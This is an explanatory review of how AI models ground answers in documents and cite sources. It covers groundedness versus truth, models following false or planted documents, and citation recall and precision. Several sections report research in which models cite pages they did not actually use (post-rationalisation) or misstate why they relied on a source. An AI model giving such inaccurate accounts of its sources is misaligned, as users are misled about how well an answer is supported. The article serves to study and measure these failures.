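# Showing users the source of an AI assistant's answer: effects on trust, and how grounded answers can still mislead

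## What a grounded answer is, and why its source is shown

A grounded answer is one that an AI assistant writes from a document as well as from the conversation with the user. The document may be a web page, a news article, a company manual or a file the user uploaded. This process is called grounded generation. Source disclosure means telling the user which document an answer came from. A citation does this on the screen with a link, a number, an icon or a quoted excerpt.

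A language model can also answer without any document, using what it learned in training. Such an answer may be out of date or invented, and the reader can't tell. A document gives the model current material to work from, and citing it lets the reader check the answer.

### From question to citation

Google's developer guide, *Grounding with Google Search*, explains the process step by step using the question of who won Euro 2024, the European football championship for men's national teams.

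1. The user asks, and the application sends the question to the model with web search switched on.
2. The model assesses whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes a query such as "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and runs it. This step, searching the web or some other collection for documents to give to the model, is retrieval.
3. The model processes the results and writes its answer: Spain won, beating England 2–1 in the final, and it was Spain's record fourth title.
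4. The software returns the text with its citations. Each citation is a web address plus the start and end positions of the text it covers. The sentence about the final links to Al Jazeera, and the sentence about the fourth title links to UEFA, which governs the sport in Europe.

Web search is only one way to give the model a document. The survey *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a healthcare company that wants its chatbot to answer from articles the company considers authoritative. In this case, the operator (whoever runs the assistant and decides which documents it may use) chooses them before the user asks anything.

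What the user then sees varies by product and device. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) covers nine assistants as they were in July 2025. All nine placed references within the text of the answer, and six also used a sidebar. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT answers that use search may have citations in the text; when they don't, the user has to open a "Sources" panel. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, highlight up to three sources on a desktop screen. On a phone, they may show none until the user taps "Show more", according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026).

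How often people see a cited answer depends on the product and on what they ask. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on chat histories donated by 613 users. ChatGPT had searched the web in 42,273 of 690,754 exchanges, about 6%, and the shares for Claude, Grok and DeepSeek were between 3% and 6%. These averages include older conversations, and the share has been rising. The figures are much higher for factual questions. *Sources of Truth* (2026) audited 1,140 answers to mental-health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews, and only 83 (7.3%) had no citation.

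Estimates of how many Google searches show an AI Overview range from 14% to 97%. The low figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which covered 55,393 trending searches. Few of these were phrased as questions, but among those that were, the rate was 64.7%. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found the high figure in a set of 499 English queries. Two commercial trackers put the rate at about 43% and 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, so even the lowest rate would make these answers routine.

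### Grounded is not the same as true

Groundedness is the degree to which a response matches its source document, whether or not the document is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a test that a person can apply. A statement *s* passes if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the passage the system offers for it.

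Before checking an answer against the passage, the tester has to add any missing context. Suppose the user follows up with "By how much?" and the assistant replies "They won by one goal." That sentence can't be tested on its own because it doesn't say who won or which match. The tester expands it to "Spain won the final of Euro 2024 by one goal" and then checks the passage, where a score of 2–1 is enough because the test allows simple arithmetic. The tester also has to consider the date, since "Spain are the reigning European champions" is a statement about a particular moment.

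Software can automate this check. *FactCG* (2025) uses nearly the same definition and counts a claim as ungrounded if the document contradicts it or does not settle it. The program scores each claim against its document from 0 to 1, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. People choose that threshold, so a product's "grounded" label partly reflects how strict its makers decided to be.

Factual accuracy is the degree to which a response is true of the world. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their test, along with the quality of the source. The football question shows how the two properties come apart:

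| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The document is a match report with Spain as the winner. The assistant answers "Spain". | The document is a preview from the day before the final. The assistant answers "Spain", from its training. |
| **False** | The document is a hoax with England as the winner. The assistant answers "England". | The document is a match report with Spain as the winner. The assistant answers "England". |

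A grounded falsehood is the hardest of these for a user to catch, because checking the answer against its source confirms it. The reader who clicks through finds an article saying England won, as the assistant reported. Researchers build such cases to test whether a model is using its document or its memory. In the datasets of *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023), every passage implies something false, so the answer that fits the passage is always wrong.

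Lawyers may expect more of a "grounded" answer than computer scientists do. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, calls an answer grounded only if it rests on case law that governs the question. The study classes an answer that accurately reports a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction as "misgrounded", though it would count as grounded in the usual computer-science sense.

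Source credibility is how much a document or its publisher deserves to be believed. Ouyang and Narechania measure it with the CRAAP checklist, which scores currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, each from 1 to 4. One social media post in their study scored 4 for currency and relevance but only 1 for authority, because it came from a personal blog with no formal credentials. Credibility is a reason to expect the truth but doesn't guarantee it. For example, UEFA's website could misprint a score that an anonymous fan gets right.

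Trust is calibrated when it is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Suppose Spain beat England in a match, but an assistant tells some users that Spain won and others that England won, and 70% of each group believe it. The assistant then starts to show citations, and belief rises to 90% in both groups. Users are no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and more of them now accept the wrong answer, which is called overreliance. If belief had instead risen to 90% for Spain and dropped to 40% for England, the citations would have made users' trust better calibrated.

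### The 2021 argument for disclosure

*Focused Attention Improves Document-Grounded Generation* (Prabhumoye, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) contains an early, brief case for naming the source, though most of the paper concerns model design. It models a response as a text *x* drawn from a probability distribution *p*(*x* | *c*, *d*), where *c* is the conversation so far, which provides the background, and *d* is the document, which provides the content.

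Their first claim is that the document makes responses richer. A model that has only the conversation tends to give replies that would fit almost anywhere, such as "Yes, I agree", or to make up a detail. With a document, it can contribute a fact. The experiments modestly support this claim. In one, crowdworkers read replies from two models in conversations about films and chose the reply that contained information from the document and fitted the conversation. Both models had the document, but one had an extra attention mechanism devoted to it. The crowdworkers preferred that model in 34.4% of comparisons and the other in 23.3%, and had no preference in the rest.

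The second claim, from the paper's closing remarks on ethics, is that an assistant that bases its responses on particular sources can name them, letting the user make an informed decision about whether to trust the response. The paper also expresses hope that disclosure will build trust in assistants such as Alexa and Siri and make responses more credible.

Those two hopes are compatible as long as the answers are right. When an answer is wrong, an informed user should reject it, while a general rise in credibility would lead the user to accept it. Google's guide mentions only building trust, and recommends that developers use citations for that purpose. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested their models for closeness to human-written text, relevance and fluency, but did not test how a displayed source affects users, so their paper does not show which effect is stronger.

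They also warned that a response rich in content need not be correct, and that a model working from a false document will produce a false answer. In an appendix, they illustrate potential misuses of such models with a few hand-picked news articles. The output, they write, "entirely depends" on the document. Their own error analysis suggests that this is a little too strong, because a model can have the right document and still stray from it. They inspected 60 updates to Wikipedia articles that a model had written from news stories. In 23% the model had left out or invented part of the information, and another 7% were wrong. The sample excluded the outputs closest to the human-written version, so these shares probably overstate the model's error rate.

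### Four conditions for disclosure to work

For the user's decision to be an informed one, four things have to hold:

1. The document is credible.
2. The answer matches the document.
3. The named document is the one the model used.
4. The user looks at the source and is able to judge it.

These four requirements are separate, and the result fails if any one of them fails. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in three.

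A citation is only as credible as the document it names. If the page is a hoax claiming that England won, naming it helps only users who recognise the hoax. Researchers disagree about how credible the cited pages generally are. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that Google's AI answers cite more low-credibility sources than its traditional results do, while Xu and colleagues found the reverse. Aral, Li and Zuo sorted websites into broad classes. Xu and colleagues used more recent searches and gave each site a numerical score, which can separate a careful newspaper from a careless one in the same class. Their result probably deserves more weight, at least for trending topics in the United States.

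Better documents would not by themselves produce better-grounded answers. An assistant can cite UEFA's own match report and still get the score wrong. Xu and colleagues also split AI Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The credibility of the pages made little difference to that share.

It is harder for an outsider to tell whether the model used the source it cites. A model might take the winner from a fan forum but link only to UEFA, so a user who then assesses UEFA's reliability is judging the wrong source. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported by pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. This doesn't prove that the model took the claims from those pages, but it does mean that the displayed sources are an incomplete record of what the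 model had to work with.

That leaves the user to judge the source. Almost anyone can tell UEFA's website from a joke site, but far fewer people could tell which of two pages about a drug's dose is reliable. Users may also not look at the sources at all. Ouyang and Narechania watched 12 students use the nine assistants, and the rates at which they hovered over or clicked on references were below 25% for every assistant. The sample is very small, but the students were there to evaluate the accuracy of the answers, which should have encouraged checking. A citation may also affect people who never open it, because it makes the answer look supported. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) calls this an illusion of evidence, because the number of links doesn't show whether the assistant found the right sources or interpreted them correctly.

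## How the choice of document changes the answer

In the formula *p*(*x* | *c*, *d*) from Prabhumoye and colleagues, the model writes the response *x* one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the document *d* can change the probability of each token.

Changing the document *d* while keeping the conversation *c* the same shows what the document contributes. In the Euro 2024 example, replacing the match report with the hoax may change the most likely answer from "Spain" to "England". Document sensitivity is how much the answer to a fixed question changes when the model gets a different document.

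### The 2021 model

Prabhumoye and colleagues built their model, DoHA (Document Headed Attention), on BART, an existing language model with two parts. An encoder turns the input text into a list of vectors, and a decoder uses those vectors to write the response. The simplest way to ground BART in a document is to join the conversation and the document into one text and encode that. The drawback is that the decoder then has no explicit marker of which vectors come from the conversation and which from the document. DoHA separates them:

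1. The encoder reads the conversation alone, giving *h*<sub>c</sub> = Encoder(*c*).
2. The same encoder reads the conversation and the document together, giving *h*<sub>d</sub> = Encoder([*c*; *d*]). This lets the user's question affect how the encoder represents the document.
3. Before choosing the next token, the decoder attends to what it has written so far. Attention is a weighted average of vectors, with the largest weights on those most relevant to the next token.
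4. The decoder attends to *h*<sub>c</sub>.
5. The decoder attends to *h*<sub>d</sub>, using a separate set of weights.

DoHA is named after step 5, which it adds. The weights in step 5 start as a copy of those in step 4, and training then adjusts them. Steps 3 to 5 repeat in every layer of the decoder.

Training minimises the loss −log *p*(*x* | *c*, *d*), where *x* is a response that a person wrote, *c* is the context and *d* is the document. This loss doesn't measure whether the document is true. If the person took a fact from the document, the model gets a lower loss by taking it too.

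DoHA's output overlapped more with human-written text than plain BART's did. On BLEU-4, which scores this overlap from 0 to 100, DoHA scored 20.9 and BART 16.9 for conversations about films. The gap was smaller for conversations on general topics, where DoHA scored 8.2 and BART 7.8. It's less clear that DoHA's extra attention made the model use its document more. On topics absent from the training data, crowdworkers preferred plain BART for relevance to the document and conversation in 30.0% of comparisons and DoHA in 26.6%. They had to read seven passages for each reply, which may have made their judgements noisy.

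Many replies don't need a document. The researchers inspected 60 film replies from a version of the model without step 5, leaving out those closest to the human version. In 43% of them, neither the model nor the human writer used the document. For example, when a user remarked that the shark was realistic, the model replied that it had become terrified of the ocean.

### Giving the model false articles

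Prabhumoye and colleagues also showed how someone could misuse such a model. They picked a few news articles that contained inaccurate information and gave them to two versions of DoHA. One version had learned to write updates for Wikipedia, and the other had learned to converse. The Wikipedia version got the same passage on climate change each time, with a different article. The conversational version got a short question that the researchers had written. The six outputs came from five articles, A to E:

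| Version | Fixed context | Article | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Passage on climate change | A | Most scientists agree that climate change is occurring, but many believe it is a hoax. |
| Wikipedia | Passage on climate change | B | "Some scientists dismiss the existence of climate change." |
| Wikipedia | Passage on climate change | C | Scientific opinion is that the planet warmed at least three million years ago. |
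| Conversation | Question about rising sea levels | B | "I think the rise of sea levels is a big money making hoax." |
| Conversation | Question about rising sea levels | D | It is crazy to believe the oceans will rise when people are investing $15 million to live on islands. |
| Conversation | Is the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, helping the public? | E | It has great benefits, and it has made millions of Americans lose their insurance plan. |

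The Wikipedia passage in the model's input correctly stated that human emissions drive global warming, but the model still wrote three sentences that dispute or muddle this point. The accurate passage did not prevent a bad document from distorting the answer.

For Article B, the Wikipedia version attributed the denial to "some scientists", so a reader could at least ask which ones. The conversational version presented the denial as the assistant's own opinion. A user who saw only that reply could not tell that the claim came from a news article, which is a good argument for naming the source.

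The demonstration shows that false articles can lead to false answers, but not how often. The researchers chose the articles by hand and reported six outputs, without a failure rate. They used only inaccurate articles, so there is no comparison with answers based on an accurate article or no article. The two replies about sea levels give different arguments for the same wrong conclusion, and neither shows a correct answer becoming incorrect. The tables link to the articles but don't print them, so it is hard to judge how faithfully the model repeated them. No users took part. The model was small by current standards, and the conversational version could read at most 900 tokens at a time.

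### Following the document and being right

An answer is not grounded if the model ignores its document, and citing the document would then mislead the user. But a model that always follows its document is only as accurate as the document, so the search engine or operator that picks the document also determines the answer. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) conclude in *Task Matters* that forcing a model to follow its document can do harm, and so can letting it rely only on its training.

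Measuring document sensitivity takes a set of questions with known answers. For each question *i*, the tester prepares one true document and one false document, asks the question once with each, and compares the two answers, *a*<sub>i</sub>(true) and *a*<sub>i</sub>(false). Sensitivity is the share of questions on which they differ:

*S* = (number of questions where *a*<sub>i</sub>(true) ≠ *a*<sub>i</sub>(false)) / (total number of questions)

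A rewording of the same answer doesn't count as a change. Asking each question without any document also helps, because it shows what the model would have answered from its training.

Suppose there are 100 questions, and the model can answer 60 of them correctly from training. Its results depend on how it treats the documents:

| Behaviour | Answers that change | Correct with true documents | Correct with false documents | Correct if 80% of documents are true |
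|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the document | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Never follows the document | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Follows the document unless its own answer is right | 40 | 100 | 60 | 92 |

Let *q* be the share of documents that are true and *m* the share of questions that the model gets right from training. Always following the document gives an accuracy of *q*, and never following it gives *m*. In this example, always following is better if more than 60% of the documents are true. Following at random a fraction *f* of the time gives *fq* + (1 − *f*)*m*, which can't exceed the higher of *q* and *m*. Only selective following can do better, with an accuracy of *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*.

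Selective following requires the model to detect when its own answer is right. It also makes some answers ungrounded. With 100 false documents, the selective model's answers contradict the documents on 60 questions, so it shouldn't cite those documents as support.

The number of changed answers doesn't show whether the changes are good ones. Another model might also change 40 answers, but by dropping correct answers when given a false document and keeping wrong answers when given a true one. It would get 60 questions right with true documents and only 20 with false ones. A test should therefore report accuracy under each condition as well as sensitivity.

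### When the document contradicts the model's training

Recent models nearly always follow a short statement that contradicts their training, unless the prompt gives them a reason not to. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Just before each question was a false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed.

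There were two variations. In one, the model first answered the question unaided, and then got the false sentence with a note that a new source disagreed. In the other, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence:

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
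|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The instruction mattered much more than the choice of model for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. When the prompt limited the models to the document, all five followed the false sentence every time. A model that often follows the document may therefore still have the correct answer, but treat the document as what the user wants it to use.

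Both models also switched to false answers more often when the subject was obscure. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one on 95% of questions about the most obscure subjects and 72% of those about the most famous. GPT-5.5's figures were almost the same.

Following the document is sometimes reasonable, since without one GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. But in a further variation, where the prompt stated each model's earlier answer before presenting the false sentence, GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 98% of the questions it had originally got right, and Claude on 93%.

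These rates come from bare sentences with no publisher or supporting argument, and they may not carry over to real web pages. Sun and colleagues used longer passages and found that models have more trouble setting aside a plausible passage than an implausible one. They first recorded each model's answer from training, then gave it a passage that agreed, a plausible passage that disagreed, or an implausible passage that disagreed. One question asked what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's own answer was a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible alternative was the pull of Mars's gravity and an implausible one was a dance party.

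The researchers told the models to answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The low score means that the passage influenced the answer when the model was supposed to disregard it. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 accepted falsehoods, because the plausible passages came from questions with more than one acceptable answer.

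This seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that the same kind of instruction works well. The two prompts differed, and only Jeripity Venkata's is known to have warned of possible errors. But when Sun and colleagues varied the strength of their instructions, the overall scores changed while the pattern stayed the same. The more likely explanation is that an instruction helps more against an unsupported sentence than against a passage with evidence in it.

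Models can also stray from a document they should follow. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage provided, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its training. That tendency could protect a user from a ridiculous web page, but it would be a nuisance if the user wanted an accurate summary of the page.

An assistant can report a disagreement between the document and its training instead of choosing between them. In another test, Sun and colleagues gave the model two conflicting passages and required it to present both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was implausible. Both scores are well short of reliable, even though the model only had to report what the passages contained.

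Older experiments found that models deferred less to documents, partly because of how researchers made the false ones. Jeripity Venkata compares a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues with a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues. Longpre's team replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one but left other details that still fitted the original name, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. Xie's team wrote fluent new passages supporting the wrong answer, and models followed about 96% of them. Coherence is a plausible explanation for the gap, but neither study varied coherence alone.

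*ClashEval* (2024) separated cases where only the model's own answer was right from cases where only the document was right. When the document was wrong, Claude Opus followed it 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. When only the document was right, all three followed it between 84% and 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore the most selective of the three, and GPT-3.5 the least. The newer models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed false information at higher rates, but the questions and documents differ too much to conclude that models have become more likely to do so.

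A document can displace a model's correct answer without contradicting it. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which adding an irrelevant passage led six models, in more than 60% of cases, to disregard what they had learned.

### When documents contradict each other

A web search usually returns several documents, and they may disagree. The answer then depends on which document the model favours. Researchers have tested how position, repetition, apparent authority, relevance and the quality of the supporting evidence affect this choice.

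**Position.** A single false article at the top of the search results can mislead a model. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Because the people and events were invented, a model couldn't answer from training and had to compare articles. The models had a generous search limit, and the true information was always available.

Shah and Ozgur then placed one false article first in the results of the model's first search. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and the accuracy of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 made only 6.6 calls to its search and reading tools per question, up from 6.5. The models remained confident in their wrong answers. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%, so the questions were answerable, though this was a small sample from one of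 the four worlds.

The false article's top position may not have caused the collapse. Shah and Ozgur didn't test the article in second or fifth place. They had also written it specifically for the topic of the question, with invented statistics and studies, so it may have been persuasive wherever it appeared. According to *MillStone* (2025), the study that introduced ConflictBank, a large dataset, found instead that larger models favour evidence that comes later. There is good reason to think that order matters, but the evidence doesn't show that the first document always has the most influence.

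**Authority and repetition.** Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source's name. They gave 13 models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The two tables in a pair were identical except for one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source, such as a civil registry or a social media user, and measured the change in the model's choice:

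source preference = *P*(A | tables with sources) − *P*(A | tables without sources)

If a model gives option A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues tested each pair in both orders so that position would not distort the result.

Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These preferences are often sensible, but they give an advantage to sources that look official. All the sources were fictional, so none had a record of accuracy for the models to use.

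Repetition reversed this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, the models' preference shifted by an average of 30 points, and all 13 models now favoured the social media version. The shift was similar, at 34 points, when the identical tables came from two different users, but only 6 points when a single table named both users as its sources. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who supported the claim. They could likewise favour a false story that several websites have copied word for word.

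Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. In one small model, training combined with an instruction to consider credibility removed up to 79% of the repetition effect while keeping most of the preference for official sources. Schuster and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download, and asked them to pick an option without reasoning first. A model that reasons before answering may behave differently.

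A document can be relevant to a question and still be wrong. For *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) collected 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages of mixed authority. One question was whether drinking water with meals dilutes the stomach's juices enough to affect digestion. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, says drinking water with meals causes no problems, while some lifestyle blogs claim that it does.

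With all ten pages, five models answered between 51% and 58% of the questions correctly, hardly better than chance. The researchers then had each model score the pages and keep only the best one, three or five. Keeping the most relevant pages made four of the five models less accurate. Keeping pages from the most authoritative websites, which the models judged from the web addresses alone, raised accuracy to between 63% and 77%.

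So the models could recognise an authoritative website when asked, but didn't make good use of that ability when answering the question. This result is weaker than the clear preference for official sources that Schuster and colleagues found. Their tables didn't differ in style or argument, whereas on a real page such differences may influence a model more than the publisher's name does. Yao and colleagues found some support for this when they asked models to rank websites by authority: adding text from the pages usually made the rankings worse when a model judged several sites together. Their standard of authority was PageRank, which scores a site by the links it receives from other important sites, so a respected specialist blog could rank below a popular news aggregator. With only 120 questions, each accuracy figure is also uncertain by up to nine percentage points either way.

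**Supporting evidence.** Models that reject a false claim on its own may accept it when it comes with convincing evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence and 3.91 with polished but fabricated evidence. Less convincing fabrications from an earlier method did not raise the average, which was 1.72 with them. Polished evidence raised GPT-5's average for the subtlest claims less on health (from 1.67 to 3.21) than on sport (from 2.17 to 4.08).

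Human experts also judged 89.5% of this fabricated evidence to be credible, so the models' errors don't show that they are unusually easy to mislead. Checking the evidence against an independent source would help. GPT-5 could have done this in Shah and Ozgur's experiment but mostly didn't.

Asking a model what persuades it is a poor substitute for testing it. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) describes an experiment in which models answered a disputed question from two paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and the other "no". The researchers tested the paragraphs in both orders and recorded which one the answer agreed with. They also asked the models whether each paragraph was convincing, and found little correlation between these judgements and the models' answers. Schuster and colleagues found a closer match for types of source. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models'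 stated preference pointed the same way as their behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, it pointed the opposite way. An assistant that says it relied on a page because the publisher is reputable may therefore be wrong about its reason, even if the publisher is reputable.

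## How a citation is attached, and how often it supports the claim

How far a reader can rely on a citation depends partly on when the system attaches it. The system can do this after the model has written the answer, while the model is writing it, or beforehand, when the system picks the passages the answer will use.

### Three ways to attach a citation

In the first method, the model writes a claim, such as "Spain won Euro 2024", then a separate search looks for pages that support it, and the software attaches the best match. The page may be real and support the claim, but the claim can't have come from it, because the model wrote the claim before the search began. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such citations unfaithful by design. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for grounded generation that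 starts with a search.) The same problem arises if the model was using other documents as it wrote, because the second search ignores them. A search for support may also pass over pages that contradict the claim.

In the second method, the model cites as it writes. The software numbers the retrieved passages and puts them in the prompt, the model ends each sentence with a passage's number, and the software turns that number into a link. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) use a strict version in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They tell the model to answer only from five passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages aren't enough to answer the question.

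If the software rejects any number that isn't on the list, every citation leads to a document the model was given. It may still be the wrong document, because the model predicts the number like any other token. The model may also add citations later than it appears to. Command R+, which Cohere trained to write grounded answers, first predicts which documents are relevant and which ones to cite. It then writes the answer without citations, and writes it again with them.

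The third method ties the answer to exact passages. Some systems select the passages first and write from them. Others return the position of the supporting text along with the answer. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's citation feature for developers does this. Software can then easily catch an invented quotation by checking whether it appears word for word in the document. But a genuine quotation can still fail to support the sentence next to it. For example, "Spain beat England 2–1" doesn't establish that Spain dominated the match.

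Finding the exact passage is harder than finding the right document, and a system can get better at one while getting worse at the other. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), one model's score for finding the right passage rose from 6.2 to 24.2 out of 100, while its score for finding the right document fell from 58.1 to 49.3. A second model's passage score fell while its document score rose.

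### Labelling how a sentence uses its source

Even an exact passage leaves the reader to work out how it supports the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to state this for every sentence. After each one, the model lists the document, the sentence within it, and one of three relations:

- **Quotation:** the answer copies or closely paraphrases the source. The source reports that Spain beat England 2–1, and so does the answer.
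- **Compression:** the answer summarises information from one or more source sentences. Three match reports become "Spain beat Germany, France and England on the way to the title."
- **Inference:** the answer draws a conclusion that the source doesn't state. A score of 2–1 becomes "Spain won by one goal."

The training data came from 17,796 questions with documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed the labels, annotators removed faulty ones, and three experts checked that the listed sentences fully supported each answer sentence and that the relation was right. Wei and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate part of this data, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for staying close to the reference answer and listing the right sources and relations.

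GenProve scored 51.2 out of 100 on a measure that requires the document, the sentence and the relation all to match the reference. GLM-4.5 scored 44.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro 42.9 and GPT-5 17.9. The comparison favours GenProve because it was trained on the same kind of data, while the other models were only prompted. Exact matching also penalises a model for choosing a different sentence that supports the claim equally well. When only the document had to match, GenProve scored 92.4, so most of its errors were in the sentence or the relation.

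The models were generally much worse at inference than at quotation. Optimising for sources alone, without the reward for staying close to the reference answer, raised the score for sources to 60.3 but lowered the answer's BLEU overlap with the reference from 42.2 to 24.6.

The labels help readers see which sentences need more careful checking. But the model writes the labels itself, so an "inference" label doesn't guarantee that the conclusion follows or that the model used the listed sentence.

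### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarise how well an answer's citations support it. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Here is an invented answer about Euro 2024 with five statements and six citations:

| Statement | Cited pages | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
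|---|---|---|---|
| Spain beat England 2–1. | Match report; UEFA page | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| The final was in Berlin. | Match report | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| It was Spain's fourth title. | UEFA page | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| Mikel Oyarzabal scored the winner in the 86th minute. | Player profile that gives the scorer but not the minute | 0 of 1 | No |
| Rodri was player of the tournament. | Squad list | 0 of 1 | No |

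Citation recall = 3 / 5 = 60%

Citation precision = 4 / 6 ≈ 67%

All five statements are true, including the two that lack full support. Both measures assess only the citations, so an answer that repeats a hoax from its sources could score perfectly on both.

The result depends on how strict the judge is. The player profile supports only half of the statement it is cited for, and the table counts that as a failure. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is a method for training research agents, which are assistants that run many searches and write a long report. Under its instructions, the model judge accepts a citation that supports only some of the key points. That rule would raise precision to 5 out of 6, or 83%. The judge also has to decide which sentences need a citation. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, an uncited factual claim scores zero for recall, while an introductory phrase doesn't count.

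A system can improve its precision by citing less. If the assistant dropped the last two citations from the example, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. Citations for trivial points can also inflate the average. In one case from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long Gabby was in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The answer had five citations for the title and the fact that the book is a novel, but none for "three months", which was what the user had asked about.

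### How people and models judge support

People can use Rashkin and colleagues' "According to *P*, *s*" test to judge whether a source supports a claim, but human judging is slow and expensive. Many studies therefore use a natural language inference classifier, a small model that estimates whether one text implies another. Newer studies often give a large language model the claim, the page and written instructions.

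Onweller and colleagues use such a model to check the facts, numbers and dates in each cited sentence. A sentence passes if the page supports it or is consistent with it, and fails if the page contradicts it, omits the information or leaves it uncertain. They tuned the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, a small number for a test of 14 models.

Errors can arise before the judge reads anything. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the preceding uncited sentences. Writers often intend this, but if the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the others may unfairly fail the support check. A separate relevance check covers at most 5,000 characters of the cited page, so it can miss material further down.

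The judges also make mistakes. Onweller and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position, or text they had written. They also cite a benchmark on which GPT-3.5, after training for the task, scored only 80 out of 100 at deciding whether a source supported a claim. That model is old, but errors of this size could easily change how two assistants with similar scores rank.

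Wei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between their model judge and human raters, but that figure compares average scores for whole systems. It suggests that the judge can rank systems well, but the judge can still be wrong about many individual citations.

### When the model never used the page it cites

A cited page may support a claim that the model took from somewhere else. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. They call it faithful only if the model also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

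Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and the assistant answers "Berlin", citing a page that confirms it. The model may have taken the answer from that page, or it may have generated the answer from its training and then retrieved a page that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The user sees the same text and link in both cases.

Whether a model took its answer from the cited page or found the page afterwards hardly matters to someone checking that Berlin is the capital of Germany, because the page is good evidence either way. It matters more when the documents disagree. If a model generates a drug dose from its training and then cites the only one of five pages that agrees, the reader sees an answer that looks well supported and no sign of the other four pages.

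Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+. They asked it real questions, gave it passages from Wikipedia, and recorded which passage it cited for a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin". They then added that phrase to another passage, without supporting facts, and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random passage, 57% when it was a relevant passage the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

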